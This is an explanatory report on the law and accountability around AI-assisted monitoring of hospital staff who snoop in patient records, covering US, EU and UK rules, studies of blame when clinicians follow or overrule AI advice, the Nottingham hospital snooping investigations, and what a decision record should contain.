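The rule on notifying patients affects a backlog of alerts most directly. eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009) treats an improper access as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. One exception covers a nurse who opens the wrong patient's record in good faith while doing her job and does nothing further with what she sees. It does not cover a clerk who reads her neighbour's record without a work reason, so the hospital will usually have to tell the neighbour.

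The institution must give notice of a breach without unreasonable delay and at most 60 days after discovering it. A breach counts as discovered on the first day that any employee or agent, other than the person who committed it, knew of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". HIPAA's enforcement rules define reasonable diligence as the care and prudence expected of someone trying to meet a legal requirement in similar circumstances.

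Suppose a monitor flags snooping on 1 March, but the privacy officer is behind with her work and doesn't read the alert and confirm the violation until 1 June. Software is not an employee, so the alert alone probably doesn't give the hospital knowledge of the breach. But if a diligent hospital would have investigated on 1 March, the 60 days ended on 30 April. If the delay was reasonable, the hospital has until 31 July.

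The same problem arises when a reviewer wrongly closes an alert after a few seconds. If a call to the ward would have revealed the snooping, a regulator could argue that the hospital should have discovered it then. The hospital has the burden of proving that it gave every required notice or that the access was not a breach. But it could not reasonably investigate every shared-surname alert on the day it appears. A defensible order of priority and a record of why it left some alerts until later would help its case.

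HHS has pursued hospitals over missing log reviews. In one case, employees of a large health care provider improperly opened patient accounts for six months and sold the data of more than 12,000 patients to an identity theft ring. HHS believes regular log review could have detected and limited this misuse. Such cases concern providers that may not have reviewed their logs properly, and they offer little guidance on how carefully a reviewer must check software that already does most of the reviewing.

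### The proposed US changes

In January 2025 HHS proposed stricter security rules. Hospitals would need written procedures that state how often they review their logs. They would have to document each review and test the procedures at least once a year. They would need technology that monitors activity in real time and alerts staff to signs of unauthorised access, including when authorised users break the hospital's access policies. The requirements would cover activity by "technology assets" as well as people, which should bring access by AI assistants into the review.

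HHS says a large organisation might comply by using software that applies fixed rules to the logs and sends alerts to staff "for further review and action". A small organisation might have staff read the logs by hand several times a week. HHS therefore expects people to follow up automated alerts, but the proposal's provisions on log review contain no test for whether they did so properly.

The proposed HIPAA update treats AI mainly as a technology that hospitals need to secure. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS proposes new cybersecurity requirements as first major HIPAA update* reports that hospitals would have to assess the security risks of new AI tools, such as software that takes notes during appointments. This duty is useful, but a secure monitoring tool can still wrongly flag a nurse.

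None of this is in force, and the current rule applies until HHS finishes the new one, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*. HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, but the date has slipped to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The government now lists the rule as a long-term action, which means HHS expects no action within 12 months. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, calls such dates "typically aspirational". The proposal attracted nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, so the final text may differ from it.

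### Decisions made "solely" by software in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissal or suspension would surely qualify, but an email asking an employee why she opened a record probably would not.

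Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The article covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so whether it applies depends on what counts as human involvement. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token involvement is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. By this standard,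 a privacy officer who may not close a high-scoring alert without her manager's approval provides little human involvement, however long she spends on it.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

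For hospitals, this means that how far the score determined a decision matters more than whether a person signed it. If a human resources manager signs every dismissal letter but dismisses nearly everyone whom the monitor scores above 90, the decision was arguably made when the monitor produced the score.

One reason for caution is that the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement can also mean that the software is accurate and the manager careful. Another is that the court wanted to close a gap that arose because two companies were involved. The lender couldn't explain the score to the applicant because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and the applicant couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA if SCHUFA was not treated as having made the decision. A hospital that runs its own monitor and disciplines its own staff doesn't create this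 gap, but it would be odd if an employee had less protection from a score because her employer produced it.

Article 22 applies less clearly when software misses snooping. If the software wrongly closes an alert, the employee benefits at the patient's expense, but it is doubtful that closing the alert is a decision about the patient. She has to rely on the hospital's other duties under the GDPR. The hospital must keep her data secure and report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to her is high, the hospital must also tell her about the breach.

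### Is an access monitor a high-risk system?

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists them by use, and its employment category includes AI intended to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, or to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. A system that learns from past cases and scores how suspicious each employee's record accesses are seems to fit the monitoring description, because opening a record is behaviour at work and the score evaluates it.

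Classification under the Act depends on the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider could argue that its product is meant to protect patients, not to manage staff, but would struggle to do so if its brochure promises to identify employees for discipline. The Act's preamble exempts biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and data protection, but there is no matching exemption for monitoring workers. If a hospital evaluates staff with a tool sold for another purpose, the hospital may take on the provider's duties.

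The Act exempts some listed systems that perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, but never those that carry out *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability or behaviour. A score for how suspicious a nurse's access looks is very likely profiling, so the exemption is unlikely to cover the monitor, even if a vendor argues that it only prepares for a human investigation.

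A monitor that only applies rules written by people, such as "same surname", probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover such software. A hospital could therefore avoid these duties by using a cruder monitor that produces more false alarms. The employment category is also a poor fit for a model that only grants or refuses requests for records, unless the hospital also uses its output to judge staff.

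Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, because in the experiments on diagnosis, clinicians followed wrong advice even when they distrusted it or had trained for 20 hours.

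Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor how the system works, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before it uses the system on them. The article does not list time among the things a reviewer must have, but a hospital that gives her ten times more alerts than she can investigate has probably not given her the necessary support.

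Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, criticise the Act for offering limited guidance on building effective oversight into a system. They propose software that automatically passes risky outputs to a person and logs what triggered each review and the reviewer's reasons. They designed it for patient instructions about medication and have not tested it with users, but a log of reasons would be just as useful for access alerts.

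The duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and these include Articles 14 and 26. For now, the main rules for an EU hospital that uses a monitor to discipline staff are the GDPR and national employment law.

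### The United Kingdom after the 2025 reform

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is close to the question in SCHUFA.

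Unlike in the EU, a UK organisation can generally make significant decisions by software alone if it has a lawful reason to use the data and provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employee suspended by software alone would therefore have a right to a proper human review afterwards, but the suspension would not automatically be unlawful.

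The old restriction still applies where a decision relies even partly on sensitive data such as health information. This may affect monitors that use a patient's diagnosis to explain why an employee opened a record. It is arguable whether the diagnosis counts, since it concerns the patient and the decision concerns the employee. If it does, the hospital could not leave a significant decision about the employee to such a monitor unless it met stricter conditions, such as obtaining the employee's explicit consent. A monitor that compared only surnames and addresses would be less likely to face this restriction.

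Snooping is also a crime under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. A nurse's login does not give her that consent to read her neighbours' records. She has a defence if, for example, she reasonably believed that the hospital would have agreed had it known the circumstances. The maximum penalty under section 170 is a fine, but the Computer Misuse Act 1990 allows prison for unauthorised access to computer data. A reviewer who carelessly closes an alert does not commit the section 170 offence, because she has not improperly obtained or disclosed anything.

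The ICO has prosecuted only 16 healthcare staff in the last decade, while there were over 300 reports of unauthorised access in 2026 alone. Not every report involves a crime, and employers and professional regulators can also punish staff. Still, with fewer than two prosecutions a year, hospitals are left to find and deal with nearly all snooping themselves.

This helps to explain the regulator's letter of 12 November 2026 to over 200 health leaders. The ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, asked them to confirm personally that their organisations:

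- control who can see records, and review and remove access when appropriate;
- use effective monitoring and audit systems to spot suspicious access;
- make sure that every member of staff knows the rules and the consequences of breaking them;
- investigate suspected cases promptly, consider the effect on the patient and act on proven wrongdoing.

Leaders should have reviewed all this within the past six months. Those who haven't are expected to do so within three months, or by about mid-February 2027. The letter doesn't create new law, but the ICO will use the answers to decide what to do next. An assurance that later proved false would put the person who signed it in a difficult position. The four points don't mention AI or set a standard for checking its output, so leaders have to judge what counts as "effective" monitoring.

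### Two hundred alerts in an hour

Suppose a reviewer goes through 200 alerts in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. The software recommends closing 190 and treating 10 as violations. She confirms every recommendation, and the 10 cases go to human resources.

In the US, this probably counts as review. HIPAA requires procedures for examining logs regularly, and HHS encourages hospitals to consider automating them, so a person may not have to look at every alert. The hospital's main legal risk is that one of the 190 closed cases was a breach it would have found with reasonable diligence.

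In the EU and UK, whether the software decided the ten employees' cases depends on what human resources does with the alerts the reviewer confirmed. If it interviews each employee, checks the rota and often clears people, the reviewer has only started an investigation, and someone else makes a real decision later. If it treats a confirmed alert as proof, her 18-second review is the only human check. She can't have called the ward or considered all the relevant data in that time, so a court would probably find that the software made the decision.

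| | Ten employees reported to human resources | 190 alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| **US** | HIPAA gives them no right to a human decision | Probably a valid review, but a missed breach may start the 60-day clock |
| **EU** | Without a real check later, unlawful unless an exception applies | Probably not an Article 22 decision; security and breach duties still apply |
| **UK** | Without a real check later, the hospital must provide the safeguards for automated decisions | As in the EU, and hard to reconcile with an assurance that monitoring is effective |

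From December 2027, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act would require the hospital to give the reviewer enough training and support if the monitor is high-risk. The hospital could break this rule even if all ten employees turned out to be guilty.

Speed alone doesn't show whether a review is adequate. If 150 of the alerts concern one nurse who has been treating her neighbour for ten days, the reviewer can learn the reason for all of them with one call to the ward and close them in a minute. That leaves 59 minutes of the hour for the other 50, or about 70 seconds each. But a slow reviewer may spend five minutes reading the software's explanation without checking it against anything else.

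The hospital therefore needs evidence of what she did, some of which may already exist. Under *Auditing actions on health information*, certified US record software must log users' queries, so the log should include any patient's chart she opened to look for a reason. If the monitor displays appointments and rotas on its own screen, the hospital would need the monitor's log as well.

How often she overrides the software also helps show whether she checked its recommendations, but mainly for the ten accusations. Because violations are rare, nearly all of the 190 recommendations to close an alert could be right, and a careful reviewer might have no reason to change any of them. Accusations are wrong much more often. If half of the monitor's accusations are usually false, the chance that all ten were correct is about one in 1,000. Unless she can show what convinced her in each case, the likelier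 explanation for her accepting all ten is that she did not check.

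## Who is blamed when an AI-influenced access decision is wrong?

A privacy officer who confirms a false alert is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the decision. Whether she, the hospital or the company that sold it the software deserves blame depends on what each knew and could have done differently. The fullest evidence about real cases comes from a Nottingham hospital trust that disciplined staff for snooping, but the trust had no access monitor at the time. Experiments on blame involve AI, but they concern doctors' diagnoses and treatments, so they apply only partly to access decisions.

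### A nurse wrongly disciplined

In a hypothetical case, a nurse agrees by text message to cover a colleague's night shift on another ward. One of the patients there lives on her street, and she opens his record to check his medication. Nobody updates the rota. The AI monitor matches the two addresses, finds no work-related reason for the access and scores it 94 out of 100. The privacy officer confirms the alert after 40 seconds, and human resources gives the nurse a final written warning.

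| | What they knew | What they could change | What record would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Unrecorded shift swaps cause false alarms | Its warnings to customers, and how the screen displays gaps in the rota | Test results, manuals, other customers' complaints |
| Hospital | How late wards update rotas, and how many alerts each officer has to clear | Staffing, the cut-off for alerts, and whether a call to the ward must come before any sanction | Length of the queue that day, budget decisions, written procedures |
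| Privacy officer | The score, the address match and the rota | Her verdict, and whether she phoned the ward | Screens she opened, time spent, phone log, written reasons |
| Nurse | Why she opened the record | Very little, beyond explaining herself | The text message, and the drug chart she signed that night |

The drug chart could have settled whether the nurse was treating the patient, because a nurse who signs for a patient's tablets at 2 a.m. is evidently doing so.

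How much blame the officer deserves depends largely on her workload. If she had ten alerts that day and didn't phone the ward, she was careless. If she had 96, as in the earlier example, she could not have phoned about each one, and the managers who set her workload made such mistakes likely. But even a busy officer could have marked the alert as unresolved, if the system allowed it. Human resources could also have caught the mistake, since they would have learned about the text message by meeting with the nurse once. When the two teams work separately, each may assume that the other has checked the facts.

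### A snooper the software cleared

In a second invented case, a receptionist reads her ex-husband's record. He has an appointment at the clinic where she works, so the software counts that as a reason for the access and closes the alert automatically. Four months later, he complains that she told his sister about his diagnosis.

The receptionist is to blame for the snooping, regardless of what the software did. She knew why she opened the record, and she could have left it closed. The audit log proves that she opened it, and the sister's account is evidence of what the receptionist did next. The remaining question is who is responsible for the four months in which nobody noticed.

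The privacy officer never saw the alert, so she can hardly be at fault unless it was her job to check a sample of closed alerts and she didn't. The vendor knew that an appointment doesn't show an employee's motive, and it could have kept the software from closing alerts when the employee and patient had once shared an address. The hospital switched on automatic closing and decided how many closed alerts to sample. To decide how much blame each bears, an investigator would need the closing rule in force that day, the name of whoever approved it, and the results of any sampling.

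The officer's position changes once the complaint arrives. If she dismisses it because the software found nothing suspicious, that second mistake is hers.

### The nearest person, the informed person or the institution

The officer in the first case may become a *moral crumple zone*, a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish studied accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. She argued that the operators nearest to the failure took the blame for systems they only partly controlled, which protected the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it. A hospital that retrained the officer but left her with 96 alerts a day would be protecting its own reputation and that of its AI system in the same way.

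However, the nearest person is sometimes the right one to blame. If an officer had half an hour to spare, the rota on her screen and the authority to close the alert, she had real control, and calling her a crumple zone would excuse poor work. Elish's idea describes a common injustice, but an investigator needs another test to tell whether it has happened.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer one such test, which is that people have meaningful control over a system only if its outcomes can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. For access decisions, that person would also need the power to change the result. A "same surname" alert passes easily because any officer can see why it appeared and overrule it, but a score built from hundreds of learned weights may fail.

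In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe how hospitals can let software replace clinicians' judgment without noticing. Vendors sell products as decision support, but clinicians under pressure may use them as *decision substitution*, adopting the output with little or no assessment of their own. Janhonen and colleagues argue that if nobody could check the software's reasoning in a reasonable time, the software has in effect made the decision, and nobody can properly assign responsibility for the consequences.

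It is hard to require one informed person because the necessary knowledge is usually spread over several people. The vendor's engineer understands the score but has never seen the ward, while the ward manager knows who was on shift but not how the score works. A hospital could formally meet the requirement by sending one officer on a course and naming her as responsible. She would still be a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little control over, and the paperwork would make it easier to blame her. If an investigator found after the event that nobody qualified, that would show a fault in the system but would not settle who should compensate the nurse.

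If the hospital is held liable, the nurse would not have to prove which employee made the decisive mistake, and the hospital could try to recover the cost from the vendor. The hospital can also change staffing and settings, which an officer can't. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, explains that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, but that frameworks for AI should also cover developers and health care organisations. It adds that opaque models make it hard to prove what caused an error. Suing the vendor directly may be difficult, since *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on the UK and Ireland, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

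But holding a hospital liable may have little effect on the people responsible. A public hospital pays compensation out of money meant for patients, while the executive who refused to hire more officers keeps her job. Staff may also check less carefully if they expect the institution to pay for every mistake. In its November letter, the ICO asks hospital leaders for personal assurances about monitoring, which partly answers this objection.

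Professionals disagree about who should be legally responsible for an AI system's mistakes. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

A privacy officer who worries about blame has to guess how other people would judge her if she overruled the software and was wrong. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied such judgments in radiology. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits and decided whether the radiologist was liable, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one lawsuit, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient.

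When participants were told that a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient if the account didn't mention AI. The share was 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% if the AI had found it.

The higher figure may be fair, because a radiologist who has received a correct warning has more reason to look again than one who has received none. But jurors see only the case that went wrong, not the false warnings the same radiologist rightly dismissed. Information about the software's error rates helped to correct this. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says knowing the error rates also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted the AI.

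For access alerts, that context could matter even more. Suppose an officer closes an alert that later proves to be a real violation. A tribunal that hears only that the software scored the alert 94 will probably think her negligent. If it also hears that 99 of every 100 such alerts are false, it may well conclude that many careful officers would have closed it too.

How the radiologist works with the AI also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had again flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading the scan twice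 from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) reports that it is also not known whether two readings would reduce blame when the AI misses something.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that such judgements discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he argues that this caution leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. In access review, similar caution would harm innocent employees.

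Later evidence suggests that medical experts share some of the jurors' attitudes. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, presented a case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. A cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy, and an AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one. The doctor had followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same choice. Arranged by the dose the patient received, the average ratings were:

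| Dose given | Who judged | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | US public | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Standard | German public | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| Standard | German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | US public | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| Non-standard | German public | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard | German physicians | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, every group rated the doctor higher when the AI had agreed, and four of the six differences were statistically significant. The effects were modest, and even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale. The findings for the US match an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, which Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) describe in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

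When a doctor departs from the software's advice, a court can judge that decision against medical guidelines. Privacy officers have no comparable standard for investigating a shared address, so the score could become the standard by default. A hospital could prevent this by writing down what a competent check involves.

Fear of blame may also fade with practice. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software to prioritize chest X-rays in an NHS setting* reports that some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They had the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analysed only one X-ray.

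### Does assigning responsibility improve decisions?

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a 2026 trial by Liu and Wu in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), tested whether telling reviewers they are responsible makes them more careful. Liu and Wu randomised 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

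Each physician diagnosed ten written cases and rated their confidence, then saw ChatGPT's advice. Physicians could revise their diagnosis if it differed from ChatGPT's. One group read beforehand that the physician bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. In the "dynamic" group, a reminder of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group received no statement about responsibility.

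| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Average gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. The dynamic group did significantly better than the control group on both measures. Sharing responsibility equally made physicians' confidence a much worse guide to their accuracy. Physicians who shared responsibility equally also made more wrong diagnoses, though that increase could be due to chance. Liu and Wu suggest that people feel less accountable when they share responsibility, but did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

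The equal and dynamic groups were similar in how often they agreed with the AI and how often they changed their answers, and they did both more often than the other two groups. Their first answers were also about equally accurate. The reminder therefore seems to have affected which answers physicians changed more than how many they changed. It may have worked simply by making them stop and think, in which case a message that didn't mention responsibility might work as well.

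The trial is small. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was only four percentage points, which looks almost too good given that one lucky guess in ten cases changes a physician's accuracy by ten points. The physicians also faced no real liability, and the statements divided responsibility between physicians and developers without mentioning the hospital.

A hospital could copy the reminder by asking officers for a verdict before showing them the score, then prompting them whenever the two differ. But this would not help when the officer and the AI make the same mistake. In the trial, a physician who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case. Likewise, an officer who independently suspected the nurse would see no prompt if the score agreed.

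### How the Nottingham cases ended

In June 2023 a man killed three people in Nottingham and injured three others. Staff at Nottingham University Hospitals, the NHS trust that treated the victims, looked at their records without good reason. Software played no part in discovering this. The trust's medical director told a public inquiry that the trust learned of it only in October 2024, after the bereaved families' lawyers asked whether employees of a neighbouring mental health trust had opened the records (Shehmar, 2026, *First Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar*).

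The hospital trust closed the case in November after the first search found no one. It reopened the case in December, when a neighbouring organisation identified a doctor who worked for both of them. The doctor was temporary and had no line manager at the hospital, so staff then had to work out who should investigate.

In February 2025 the trust started reviewing everyone who had opened the records of the three people who died. Each employee's manager met them and completed a six-page form on why they had opened the records and what they had done with the information. Five senior staff checked the answers against rotas and lists of who had provided care, and could overrule the manager. Outside consultants then formally investigated employees whose explanations the senior staff did not accept.

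Shehmar (2026) reports in *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* that 50 of the 98 people identified had legitimate reasons for access and 48 were formally investigated. Nine of those 48 had no case to answer, so at least 59 of the 98 (60%) had done nothing that called for a disciplinary hearing, even though the records belonged to victims of a notorious crime. A monitor that flagged everyone who opened the records would have had a positive predictive value of at most 40%.

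The outcomes came in May 2026. The trust dismissed 11 people and gave 12 final written warnings and two first written warnings, according to Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations*. They included doctors, nurses and clerical staff.

Nobody made these employees open the records, and their contracts required confidentiality, so they were not a moral crumple zone. But the hospital had made snooping easy. None of its five main systems showed a warning when someone opened a patient's record, and receptionists at a main entrance could see clinical information until the trust removed their access. The trust reported the breach of the dead victims' records to the ICO, which took no further action because UK data protection law covers only living people.

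The investigation also relied on incomplete logs. The trust had 455 IT systems and first audited five of them. Shehmar (2026) reports in *Third Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* that a wider audit found another 50 people who had opened the dead victims' records and 542 more who had opened the survivors' records. Many of these people may have had good reasons, but before the wider audit, an employee's chance of being questioned depended partly on which system they had used.

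The Nottingham case doesn't show how a hospital treats an employee wrongly flagged by software, because no monitoring software was running. The closest comparison is the nine people who had no case to answer. Formal investigations were due to start in March 2025 and most of the reports arrived in late June, so clearing someone's name could easily take months.

The trust has since agreed to buy a monitor from Imprivata. The monitor was not yet running in May, and Shehmar expected an initial backlog because the trust would decide how many reviewers it needed only after seeing the alerts. If a real violation sits unread in that backlog, the responsibility will lie mainly with the executives who chose to set staffing after the alerts arrived, not with the reviewer who eventually opens the alert.

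Less is known about other English cases. SC Media reported in July 2026 that Cambridgeshire staff had opened an injured child's record, but did not report the outcome of the investigation or whether software had flagged the staff. After the 2024 stabbings in Southport, a routine audit found within days that 48 staff had opened victims' records without good reason. The hospital group did not tell the patients until 2026, after questions from the health service journal HSJ. The failure in that case was in how managers responded to the audit's findings.

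### What a decision record must hold

In Nottingham, managers had to ask staff in 2025 why they had opened a record in 2023. Dr Kumar, from one of the bereaved families, raised the concern that staff might justify their access after the event. Reviewers could do the same once they know that a verdict was wrong, so a hospital should record each decision as they make it:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
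|---|---|
| Model version, settings and cut-off for alerts | Whether the vendor or the hospital had changed something, and whether the same data would produce the same score again |
| Score and reason exactly as the screen showed them | What the officer knew, as opposed to what the software had calculated |
| The software's measured error rates at the time | How much trust the score deserved |
| The officer's first verdict, and when she saw the score | Whether the software changed her mind |
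| Time spent and number of alerts waiting | Whether she could have done more |
| Evidence opened, systems searched and calls made | Whether she checked anything for herself, and where nobody looked |
| Her grounds, with the time she wrote them | Whether she had a reason before anyone challenged her |
| The employee's account, and who decided on any sanction | Whether human resources made its own decision |

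In the disciplined nurse's case, this record would show that the officer spent 40 seconds on the review, had 96 alerts waiting and did not call the ward. An investigator could then see that the officer had checked very little and that the hospital had given her little chance to do more.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a broader version called *decision–action lineage*. It follows a decision from the source data through the model's recommendation to the final action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between AI agents. If one program scored accesses and another closed the alerts, a hospital would need these entries to tell which one had made a mistake.

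Software can log most of this automatically, but people have to write the reasons for each decision. At one minute each, writing reasons for the 1,938 daily alerts in the earlier example would take 32 hours a day. A hospital could instead require reasons only for alerts that an officer confirms, high-scoring alerts that an officer closes, and a random sample of the rest. It should also not judge officers by how long they spend on each alert, or some will leave alerts open to look thorough.

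The record also has to satisfy people outside the hospital. In Nottingham, a barrister reviewed all 50 employees whom the trust had cleared at the first stage and found no reason to investigate any of them formally. The families wanted to see his reasoning on each person, but the trust withheld it to protect employees' privacy, because it believed that blacking out the names would not make them anonymous. The trust later produced a separate table of roles and reasons, and after a meeting with the families it added the dates and times of access. If a hospital keeps identities separate from reasons from the start, it can show a patient why it cleared someone without identifying them.
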